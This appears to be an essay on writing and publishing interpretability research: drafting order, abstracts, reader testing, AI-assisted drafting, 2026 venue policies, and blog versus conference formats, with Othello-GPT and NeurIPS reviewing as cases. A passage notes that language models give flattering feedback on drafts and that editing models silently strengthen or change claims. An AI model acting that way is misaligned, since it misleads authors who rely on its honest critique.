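Now that interactive viewers are quick to build, a polished page is no longer a sign that somebody spent weeks with the data. It may be the product of one prompt, and it will look just as professional if it sorts or scales the examples incorrectly. Before publishing, authors should pick a few entries at random and compare them with the raw activations by hand.

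### When a static figure is enough

A static figure is enough if everything a sceptical reader needs to judge the claim fits on the page. An interactive figure is worth building if the claim covers far more cases than the authors can print, and readers would trust the claim more if they could choose which cases to see. Before building one, authors should write down a specific question that readers could answer with it but not with a static figure and a random sample of cases. If they can't think of one, they should spend the time on the static figure's caption instead.

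By this rule, the grid of attention heads and the grokking curves should stay static, since readers can already see all the relevant data. A claim about thousands of autoencoder features justifies an interactive feature browser, especially if an existing site can host it. A hand-simplified attribution graph should always link to the full one, which already exists and which readers need to check what was left out. In each case, the main message belongs in a static figure, because some readers won't open the interactive version.

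It is harder to decide whether the indirect object circuit needs an interactive figure. Its 87% is an average over template sentences, so readers will want to know whether it holds for other sentences. Two static charts, one with a separate score for each template and one with the names on which the model fails most often, would show this faster and to more readers than a page where readers test their own sentences one at a time. The charts would also still work in ten years.

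## How is the draft written and tested on readers?

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends that researchers who have chosen their claims write the paper several times, making each version longer than the last. Nanda starts with a version short enough to say aloud. After each version he rereads, edits and asks someone for comments, so that he can correct a mistake in the argument by changing a few bullet points instead of rewriting a finished draft.

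### The order of work

1. Write the narrative as bullet points, with the claims, why each one matters, and the experiments that support it.
2. Outline the introduction, including what exactly the claims are, which parts are new, and roughly why readers should believe them.
3. Outline the whole paper. Plan the figures at this stage, but don't make them yet.
4. Collect the main results and draft the figures. Check whether they really support the claims and what is missing.
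5. Turn the outline into prose with full technical detail.
6. Edit the draft repeatedly.

Authors should ask what would go wrong if they cut each item in the full outline, and cut it if they have no good answer. In the indirect object paper, the negative heads would stay because readers would otherwise wonder why some heads push against the right answer. A gallery of attention patterns for all 26 heads would probably be unnecessary.

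Nanda finds it much quicker to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. Gaps are also easier to see in an outline. Suppose Wang and colleagues had written the bullet point "26 heads reproduce 87% of the performance, so the circuit is complete". A colleague could have objected within a minute that a high score doesn't show completeness, while the team still had plenty of time to search for missing heads.

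Nanda advises starting about a month before a conference deadline, and these rounds of comments are one reason to do so. If readers take two or three days to respond at each of the six stages, the waiting alone takes 12 to 18 days.

### Dividing the time

Nanda suggests spending about the same amount of time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because readers as a group spend roughly equal time on each. For example, 1,000 people might read the abstract for one minute each and 25 might spend 40 minutes each on everything else, which is 1,000 minutes in both cases. If the abstract has 200 words and everything else has 5,000, an equal split means spending 25 times as long on each word of the abstract.

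By the same reasoning, the title should get a fifth of the time, but Nanda admits he hasn't worked out how to spend it productively. The calculation also gives every reader's minute equal weight. Bau Lab considers the few people who read every word the most important, because they include the reviewers. Researchers who want to build on a circuit may also spend days on the methods section. An equal split is therefore a good rule for polishing, but only once the technical parts are correct and complete.

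### The abstract

An abstract has to help readers who may not know which part of machine learning the paper belongs to. In Nanda's scheme, the first sentence states something uncontroversial that identifies the field, and the second presents a problem or something unknown. The third gives the main contribution, even if that loses some nuance. An optional fourth sentence explains the contribution or defines a term.

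The next few sentences each add one piece of evidence or one further claim, and at least one should include a concrete result. The last sentence or two explain why the work matters and how strong the evidence is, for example whether the paper is a preliminary step or shows that people should use a method in practice.

Here is how the scheme might work for the indirect object circuit, written as if in 2022:

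| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. | Identifies the field |
| Researchers still have few detailed explanations of how a language model performs a whole task. | Presents the problem |
| We present a circuit of 26 attention heads that helps GPT-2 small complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". | Gives the main claim |
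| Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. | Explains the claim |
| When we replace the activations of all other heads with averages and leave the rest of the model in place, it keeps 87% of its average preference for the correct name over the repeated one. | Gives the main evidence, with a number |
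| The explanation also predicts an error: when we add a sentence that repeats "Mary" too, the model prefers the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. | Adds a different kind of evidence |
| When we disable the heads that copy the name, backup heads take over, so ablation alone can make an important part look dispensable. | Adds a second claim |
| The circuit is incomplete, because removing certain sets of heads affects it and the full model very differently. | Admits the main weakness |
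| Our results show that researchers can trace much of a natural behaviour through a language model, but they cover one small model and 15 sentence templates. | Explains why it matters and how far the evidence goes |

This is about 210 words long, within the 150 to 250 that Bau Lab recommends. It avoids "logit difference", "path patching" and "name mover head" because readers can follow the argument without them. The sentence about incompleteness isn't part of Nanda's scheme, but without it the 87% would give too good an impression. The negative heads are left out because readers don't need them to understand or believe the main claim.

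### From the introduction to the appendices

Nanda describes the introduction as an extended abstract. It covers the context, technical background, main claim, most important evidence and implications, and often ends with a bulleted list of contributions. It can repeat the abstract and give away the results, because readers need to see a complicated idea more than once and many will stop after the introduction.

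Unlike the abstract, the introduction has room for definitions and for citations that support each step of an important argument. It can also separate new results from old ones. For the indirect object circuit, it would have to explain that earlier researchers had discovered induction heads, and that the new finding was their role in this task. Bau Lab recommends including a toy example early, such as a single prompt. For this circuit, the introduction could follow the sentence about Mary and John through the three main steps before mentioning any averages.

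The main text usually covers background, then methods, then results. Nanda abandons this order when each claim needs a different kind of evidence, because readers forget the first method before they reach its results. This applies to the indirect object paper, so each class of heads would get its own section, containing both the test and its result.

Bau Lab wants a paper to end with conclusions about what the work means, and warns that a list of future work looks like a list of things the authors didn't finish. Nanda often finds conclusions useless if the introduction is good, but he likes to read about follow-up work that excites the authors. Explaining why a particular follow-up experiment would matter makes it look less like unfinished work.

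Everything else can go in the appendices. Nanda compares the main text to a highlights reel of a much longer paper and doesn't think authors need to polish the rest. The appendices of the indirect object paper could hold the full list of templates, the scores of individual heads and the preliminary look at GPT-2 medium.

Moving a detail to an appendix just because it seems dull is risky. Nanda notes that some interpretability methods give useless results when researchers misapply them, and that the detail that reveals the misuse may seem unimportant to them. The main text should therefore specify what replaced the ablated activations, even if the exact procedure is in an appendix.

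### Finding out what readers understood

The illusion of transparency makes authors poor judges of their own drafts. A simple test is to have someone read the abstract once and then, without looking at it, repeat the claim in their own words. With the model abstract above, a likely answer is "the circuit gets 87% of the sentences right", which is wrong because the 87% is a share of the model's average preference, not of the sentences. Authors then need to rewrite the sentence as well as correct the reader, since they won't be there to correct the next person who misunderstands it.

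A newcomer can mark every term they would have to look up. Nanda would define a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector but not a transformer, so a suitable newcomer knows machine learning but not interpretability. Newcomers won't mark words they wrongly think they understand, such as "faithfulness" or "completeness", so authors should also ask them what a few of these words mean in the paper.

Sceptical readers are most useful if authors ask them to name the weakest experiment and explain what would convince them instead. A general request for comments makes it too easy to be polite. A sceptic who read the indirect object paper might have picked the 87% figure and asked whether it would hold under a different kind of ablation, which Miller and colleagues tested two years later. If the headline claim depends on the weak experiment, the authors have to strengthen the experiment or weaken the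 claim. Otherwise they can move the experiment to an appendix or drop it.

Experts often skim papers. *Paper Writing Best Practices*, a checklist from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), says experts should have a good chance of understanding the contributions if they read the problem definition, skim the notation, and then look at the claims and their justification. Authors can test a draft by giving a colleague ten minutes to read it this way and then checking what the colleague missed.

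For papers with equations, Bau Lab passes on advice from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wanted sentences to flow even if the reader replaces every formula with "blah". Authors can test this by reading a page aloud.

Readers can be hard to find just before a deadline, when everyone is busy. Nanda recommends swapping drafts with someone else who is writing a paper, since the exchange is usually worth the time for both. Each person can read a paper for the first time only once, so authors should save at least one new reader for the final draft.

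Language models are always available as test readers, but their feedback tends to be flattering. Nanda suggests telling the model that someone else wrote the text and asking for help giving that person direct criticism. A model is still a poor substitute for a newcomer. If its training data covered name mover heads, for example, it may not point out that the draft never explains them.

### Writing with AI

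Nanda suggested in 2025 that authors have a language model summarise their research notes. He also suggested that authors with writer's block give it the outline and some relevant papers and ask for a first draft, but told them not to simply copy this draft into the paper. The draft sometimes contains good ideas, and if it is bad, the frustration can be enough to get the author writing.

By 2026, researchers could put advice like this into an instruction file, a text document that an AI agent reads before it starts work. It might contain the scheme for the abstract, a glossary, and a list of verbs that suit each kind of evidence. Researchers could also instruct the agent to leave a visible gap whenever it can't find a number in the experiment logs.

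A file like this makes advice easy to reuse, but it doesn't contain the authors' knowledge of their own project. An agent that follows the rule "include a concrete result" might include the 87% without explaining what it is a percentage of. An agent also can't report that a result took five attempts unless somebody wrote that down.

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can now also insert and change text directly in LessWrong's editor. LessWrong is a forum where many interpretability researchers publish. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, authors can restrict an agent to comments and suggested edits, which they accept or reject one at a time. This setting seems better for a research write-up because the authors see each change before it enters the text.

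### What goes wrong in AI-written drafts

Some errors are easy to spot once somebody looks. Steinn Sigurðsson, scientific director of the preprint server arXiv, gave CERN Courier (2026) examples such as citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from a language model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

Changes of meaning are harder to notice. LessWrong's announcement warns that models editing a text often rephrase sentences, add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change its claims, and that authors miss this because they skim over the typical AI style. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track similarly complain that AI-generated text is often slick but sometimes far from what the authors intended (NeurIPS, 2026).

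Interpretability papers are especially vulnerable to this problem because the strength of a claim often depends on the verb. A model that smooths the prose could easily turn "a probe can read the user's language from layer 10" into the shorter but much stronger "layer 10 encodes the user's language". Better models may not solve this, since readers used to take clumsy style as a warning, and it is the easiest fault to remove.

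These examples and editors' impressions show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. The available counts are estimates of how many papers are AI-generated, and a paper that a model wrote may still be accurate. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods and found a substantial rise in AI-generated text in arXiv papers. It was more common in review papers than in others, but there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers outside that category.

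### The rules in late 2026

arXiv allows authors to use AI, requires them to report significant use, and doesn't accept an AI as an author. Everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. In the statement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, he reasons that nobody can then trust anything in the paper.

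Accounts differ slightly on what happens after the ban. Tay, a university librarian, reports that a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before it can go on arXiv. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv requires this in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. He also said that arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. One person's unchecked reference list could therefore get a whole team suspended.

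Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how to deal with AI tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether AI helped to propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting or editing the text. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to help readers judge the research, but interpreting a result is hard to separate from drafting the paragraph that explains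 it. A model that changes "predicts" to "represents" has arguably changed both the wording and the interpretation. If a model introduces a substantial falsehood, ICLR treats it as an ethics violation by the authors and may reject the paper without review.

NeurIPS has varied its rules on AI use by year and by type of paper. In 2025, it welcomed any suitable tool and asked authors to describe AI use that formed part of their method. But for the 2026 position paper track, it required papers to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs reasoned that heavy use of AI has little benefit in papers whose whole purpose is to argue a position.

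LessWrong requires model-written text to go in labelled blocks that name the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. The same rule applies to text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Light editing, code and help with research are exempt. The site automatically rejects posts whose text outside those blocks scores above a threshold on its AI detector.

It isn't clear how well anyone can enforce such rules. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. Sigurðsson said that detection tools soon go out of date as models and their users change. The rules mostly catch made-up references, which are easier to prove than subtly overstated claims but do readers less harm.

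### How much help is too much?

Nanda objected to LessWrong's rule in the discussion below the announcement. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice, and then edits the result. Several of his well-known posts, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had substantial AI help, and he feared that labelling them would lead readers to ignore them.

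The moderators replied that these posts were fine and that the site's detector scored them 0.0. Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. One moderator didn't trust people to judge this, because even established users often got it wrong.

LessWrong's main argument against AI-written text is that readers treat a post as testimony. If they ask why the author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a terrible answer. In a research paper, the evidence matters more than the author's state of mind, but readers still have to take much on trust, such as how selectively the authors chose their examples.

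Writing also helps researchers discover what they think, and those who ask a language model for a finished draft may lose that chance. Dictation avoids much of this problem because the author has to explain the whole argument before the model does anything. It also seems a reasonable way to save time, especially for people who speak more easily than they write.

Authors who want AI help should at least write the headline claim, the abstract and the limitations themselves. If a model then edits the draft, they can compare the two versions and check every changed verb, number and qualifier against the experiment.

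## Should the finding appear as a blog post, a conference paper or both?

Interpretability results are often published more than once. A finding may start as a forum post, become a preprint and appear in conference proceedings a year later. Each version takes time that could go into the next experiment, so authors need to know what another version would add.

### What each format offers

The table describes typical cases, and the times start from a finished draft.

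| Format | Speed and length | Checks before publication | Readers and career credit | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Hours or days; any length | Comments from anyone the author asks | Mostly interpretability and AI safety researchers; little formal credit | Plenty, including guesses and dead ends |
| Transformer Circuits paper | Weeks or months; often very long | Colleagues, sometimes invited outsiders | Specialists and some general readers; credit rests on the team's reputation | Plenty |
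| Short update on the same site | Days or weeks; a paragraph to a few pages | Colleagues | Specialists; little formal credit | The most, since readers expect rough work |
| arXiv preprint | Days; any length | Moderation but no peer review | Machine learning researchers generally; easy to cite | Plenty, though most authors imitate a conference paper |
| Workshop paper | A month or more; usually short | Fairly light peer review | Specialists at one meeting; some credit | Moderate |
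| Conference paper | About four months; around nine pages plus appendices | Usually three or more reviewers | Machine learning researchers generally; the most credit | Little in the main text |

Only Anthropic's team and its collaborators publish on the Transformer Circuits thread. Other researchers can get much the same freedom from a personal website and a forum post.

The thread's short updates show that many kinds of material are worth publishing when readers expect less. Anthropic's April 2024 update contains a recipe for training sparse autoencoders, a preliminary experiment, an open problem with a proposed solution, comments on other groups' papers and an essay on a discredited theory of heat. The team warns that it hadn't tested every choice in the recipe separately, so some steps may be unnecessary. Other groups could still use the recipe the day it was published, though a conference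 reviewer could reasonably object to the missing tests.

The request to read these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting appears only once, at the top of the page. The October 2026 update gives its item its own link, and someone who follows that link from social media may never see the request, so it would be safer to repeat it beside each item.

A short format can still include bad news. Anthropic's June 2026 update summarises a paper on autoencoders that average a model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation. It leaves the details to the paper but includes both a favourable and an unfavourable result. A language model judged the new features better at describing a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, the new features scored only 74%, compared with 95% for ordinary ones.

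### One Othello result in two formats

The finding that a model trained on Othello represents the board linearly appeared as both a blog post and a workshop paper, so readers can see what changed between them.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move can change the colour of discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The network was never given the board, but non-linear probes could read the board's state from its activations. Linear probes did poorly, which conflicted with many researchers' expectation that models represent features as directions.

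*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) found that the model, which plays both colours, records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. The direction for "black" therefore reverses after every move, so the linear probes, which had been trained to detect colour across all moves, couldn't find it. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked almost perfectly.

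Nanda opens the post by saying that he got the main results in about 20 hours, as an experiment in doing research quickly, and that he was confident in them but expected mistakes in the details. He calls the interventions the weakest part. He had changed the model's representation of the board in a handful of positions, and its predicted moves changed accordingly, but he hadn't tested this systematically, and some cases worked only after he adjusted the strength or the layer. He lists things to clean up before writing a "real paper", including training a better probe and running the benchmark from the original study.

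Nanda devotes about half the post to project suggestions for newcomers and the story of the research, including dead ends, rather than the result. He stared at attention patterns without learning much, then noticed a neuron that seemed to follow opposite colours on alternate moves. At that moment he wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

The paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed six months later as a preprint and appeared in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, an academic workshop on interpreting language models. In it, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did most of what was on the clean-up list. They trained a probe for every layer, tested the probes on 1,000 new games and compared them with four baselines. The best linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The original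 non-linear probes reached 98.7%, linear probes for black and white about 75%, and linear probes on an untrained network at most 37%.

The weakest part of the post improved most. The team ran the original benchmark of 1,000 positions. For each position, they changed one square in the model's representation of the board and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors. Adding a direction to the activations reduced this to 0.10, close to the 0.12 achieved by the original, more complicated method.

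Andrew Lee, who ran all the experiments in the paper, also found things that weren't in the post. The model represents which discs have just changed colour. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so the board representation can't explain everything the model does. This limits the headline claim, and it would have gone unreported if the project had ended with the post.

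The paper leaves out the story of the research, the dead ends and the projects for newcomers. It mentions in a note on contributions that Nanda led an initial version of the write-up, but it doesn't cite the post. A reader who starts from the paper would have trouble finding the material most useful to someone learning to do this kind of work.

The post says that something about the original techniques "felt off", while the paper says that its results add to the earlier study and don't contradict it. The paper's wording is fairer, since the non-linear probes did find real information, and Martin Wattenberg was an author of both studies. But its title is broader than the post's, which names Othello-GPT. The paper's title refers to "self-supervised sequence models", although all its experiments are on one small network, so a more formal format evidently doesn't guarantee a narrower claim.

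Other researchers built on the post before the workshop. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a preprint from October 2023, cites it as having "highlighted the potential" for a linear representation, which is more tentative than anything Nanda had written about his main result. Academic readers may discount blog posts in this way, though this is only one example.

### How consistent are reviewers?

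Nanda's evidence against peer review comes from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The conference chairs, who also wrote the paper, chose 10% of the submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, which didn't know about the duplication. After early withdrawals and rejections for breaking the rules, 882 of these papers remained.

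Both committees accepted 99 of these papers and neither accepted 580. They disagreed on the other 203, which is 23%. If they had decided at random while accepting the same share of papers, they would have disagreed on 35%. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but their agreement was closer to chance than to perfect.

In the same experiment, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, so a second round of reviewing would replace about half the programme. Still, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49.4% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 14.9% for a paper that the first had rejected. Acceptance is therefore informative, though much less than authors tend to assume. The most selective honours are even less informative. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three.

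Much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. The area chairs, who recommend decisions, had marked which of their recommendations could easily go the other way, and counting these near misses as agreement reduces the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and leaving those out raises the rate to 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed more favourable, which may have skewed the results.

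Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same quantity for another conference, ICLR, without duplicating any reviews. Huang fitted a statistical model to public scores from 2017 to 2025 to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed about 20–25% of the time, with no robust trend over the years. The true rate may be higher, because when Huang tested the method against the NeurIPS experiment, using the usual four reviewers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement and the measured rate was 26.6%.

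These numbers support Beygelzimer and colleagues' advice not to be too discouraged by a rejection. They don't measure bias, since two committees could agree perfectly and still share a bias. The experiment also didn't examine interpretability papers separately, and their reviewers have fewer standard methods to judge by.

### What review can add

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers the committees had split on, 48% of the responses described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In some of the others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. This may be the best argument for submitting, because reviewers who catch a mistake help the author even if other reviewers would have missed it.

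A forum post can attract equally good criticism, but nobody has to provide it. Posts by well-known researchers get careful comments within hours, while a newcomer's post may get none. At a conference, every paper that passes the initial checks gets several reviewers who have agreed to read it in full. At NeurIPS 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw their reviews.

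Reviewers there also didn't know who had written a paper, which helps authors without a famous employer, although a reviewer may still recognise a project from a preprint or a post. Huang also mentions an earlier analysis of ICLR that reported bias towards certain institutions. Still, a hiring committee outside the field can recognise an accepted paper as a credential. Nanda acknowledges that a first-author paper at a top conference can be a meaningful career boost, especially the first one or two, though he much prefers writing blog posts.

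Submitting to an academic venue also reaches people who know a different literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied the insides of language models for years with little contact. Academic researchers in natural language processing had analysed neurons, attention and probes since about 2016, and BlackboxNLP had been their main workshop since 2018. The newer mechanistic community came largely from outside that field, and many of its members joined because they were concerned about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers argued against publishing because they feared the findings would help others build dangerous systems.

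Each group missed the other's work. Many academics did not know the forums existed, and several complained publicly after seeing papers that seemed to reinvent their methods. Nanda's 2022 guide, for instance, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although others had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Academics also knew by 2019 that a badly designed probe can seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Someone who knew this would have been less surprised when Heap and colleagues found high interpretability scores for random networks in 2025.

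Saphra and Wiegreffe rely heavily on social media posts for these complaints. The posts show that people were annoyed, but not how much work was duplicated. They also saw the communities moving closer by 2024. BlackboxNLP had invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, the year it published the Othello paper, and a preprint policy that had discouraged some of them from submitting to the main language-processing conferences had ended. An author who doesn't want to submit anywhere can get some of the same benefit by asking a researcher from the other community which older papers the draft misses.

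Peer review is a limited check on whether a finding is true. Reviewers rarely have time to rerun an experiment, and both of the conflicting papers on group operations passed review. A replication by another team is much better evidence that a finding is correct than acceptance at a conference.

### Doing the science first

Nanda's compromise, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, is to do the science first, package it for reviewers last, and undo any harmful changes before posting the paper on arXiv. The order matters because trying to please reviewers can distort a project much more at the start than at the end. A team that worries about novelty in the first week may avoid a badly needed replication, whereas one that waits until the last week can only change how it describes the replication it has already done.

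A conference paper on the indirect object circuit might put a long survey of related work near the front, describe the circuit's size as a record, and move the failed completeness tests to an appendix. The first two changes are mostly harmless, though Nanda prefers related work near the end unless it motivates the paper, so he would probably move the survey back for arXiv. Moving the failed tests to an appendix hides a known weakness, so the team shouldn't do it in either version.

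The compromise leaves two versions in circulation. Readers may cite the proceedings version without knowing there is a better one, or find a number in one that isn't in the other. Researchers can explain the differences in a sentence on the first page of the arXiv version. If the paper also has a companion post, as for the Othello project, it should link to the post.

### The Jacobian lens from July to October

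The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for finding the words a model is ready to produce, appeared in many formats over a few months in 2026.

Outsiders influenced the research before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary italicizes the passages on findings that came after its first draft. Ordinary reviewers can also ask for new experiments, but readers seldom learn which ones resulted. The drawback is that Anthropic chose these commentators. However, the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues appeared with the paper in July, so readers had Nanda's replication from the first day.

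Anthropic published a version for general readers on July 6, and others followed with their own. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the lens with older tools and reproduces a small example on an open model. It cautions that calling the contents of the J-space "conscious" would be premature. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss discussed the research in their podcast episode *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*. That title assumes that consciousness requires a global workspace, which is one theory among several. Authors can't control such retellings, but they can expect them to repeat the boldest words in the original title.

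Researchers outside the original team improved the method. A LessWrong post introduced the R-lens, a variant that changes how the method traces influence backwards through the network, to try to make it more faithful in early layers. In October, an Anthropic update presented the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde in the company's fellowship programme. The original lens averages equally over many positions in the training text, although some contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a lens for each group and learns how to combine the lenses, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens's improvement, for which the update credits the LessWrong post.

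The update is only a few paragraphs long. It says the J++ lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but gives no figures. It links to a longer forum post that has them, and to the code, the finished lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. A reader who doubts the claim can try the lens on new prompts within minutes.

All this took about three months, while authors at NeurIPS 2021 waited four months just for a decision. Others could test the J-lens immediately, so waiting for reviewers before releasing it would have delayed criticism as well as use. The case is a weaker guide for findings that outsiders can't check, such as a claim about the internals of a Claude model. It is also a weaker guide for authors whose posts nobody reads, because the J-lens came from a famous laboratory.

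### System cards and incident reports

Some findings now appear in documents that aren't mainly about interpretability, such as system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic's team compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features, according to the June update. Incident reports are another likely place for such findings.

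The readers of these documents include customers, journalists and officials, who may use them to decide whether a model is safe enough. Few of them will know that a probe can detect information the model never uses. A sentence like "we found no internal signs of deception" should have the method's limits stated beside it, such as how often it detects deception in models deliberately trained to deceive. The model's release date also sets the deadline, leaving less time for checks than a research paper allows. A separate technical report can supply the evidence afterwards if the card links to it.

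### Would continuous review work better?

With all these formats, checking ends at publication, or at least later corrections are hard to find. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where researchers could attach replications, failed experiments and objections to a published claim at any time, and upload unfinished results for others to continue. Verified experts could review work, anonymously if they wished, and everyone's contributions would form a public portfolio. Over time, the community would turn the lessons into guidelines that regulators and professional auditors could use.

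Much of what specialists know about papers' problems is in chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear. Even the two versions of the Othello result are poorly connected. A page for each claim, with links to every relevant paper, post and replication, would be a modest improvement and wouldn't require any new theory.

The more ambitious parts are less convincing. Lan and colleagues suggest recording which assumptions each claim depends on, so that the platform can automatically mark the claim as very dubious and alert its followers if an assumption turns out to be false. But somebody has to decide that the assumption is false. In the dispute over group operations, an automatic system would probably have marked one explanation as refuted before anyone knew that both were partly right. They also suggest calculating a claim's probability from the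 strength of its support. Humans would still make the final judgement, but they may trust a precise number based on rough guesses more than they should.

Participation is the biggest problem. Checking other people's work earns little credit, and Distill's editors burned out doing something similar. Lan and colleagues hope that a reviewing portfolio will count on a CV, as a record of programming projects does, but employers would have to value it first. They cite LessWrong as proof that researchers will discuss each other's work voluntarily, but people who already use LessWrong may have little reason to move to a new site. They acknowledge that they have no active users yet and plan surveys and workshops to find out what researchers want. Testing the idea would take less work if they added claim pages to a forum that people already use.

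### Choosing by situation

What to do depends mostly on how strong the evidence is and what the authors need from publication.

- Someone with a curious observation and a few days' evidence should write a forum post, with its status in the first lines and a list of the checks still missing. If nobody comments, it helps to send the post to two or three people who work on the same problem.
- A newcomer with a solid result and no publications should submit it to a workshop and then, with the reviewers' objections answered, to a conference. A preprint and a short post can make the work available in the meantime, if the venue's rules on anonymity allow it.
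- A doctoral student who needs conference papers can follow Nanda's compromise, and should plan for at least one rejection. The authors in the NeurIPS experiment's companion survey typically gave their papers a 70% chance, when about a quarter got in.
- An established researcher with a secure job gains least from another acceptance. A detailed post or preprint is usually enough, but the researcher should find critics who aren't friends or employees, and someone who knows the older academic literature.
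- Authors of a negative result or a failed replication should publish at least a preprint, because people need to be able to cite it. Workshops differ in whether they welcome negative results or accept web articles, and their rules change from year to year, so authors need to read the current call for papers. They should also check whether acceptance would prevent a later conference submission.
- A team with a new tool should release the code and a demonstration with the first write-up, whatever its format. Users will find problems faster than reviewers will.
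- A company that has found something worrying inside a deployed model should put the conclusion and its uncertainty in the system card or incident report, and publish the technical evidence soon afterwards. If outsiders can't examine the model, the company should give independent researchers access before it asks anyone to rely on the finding.
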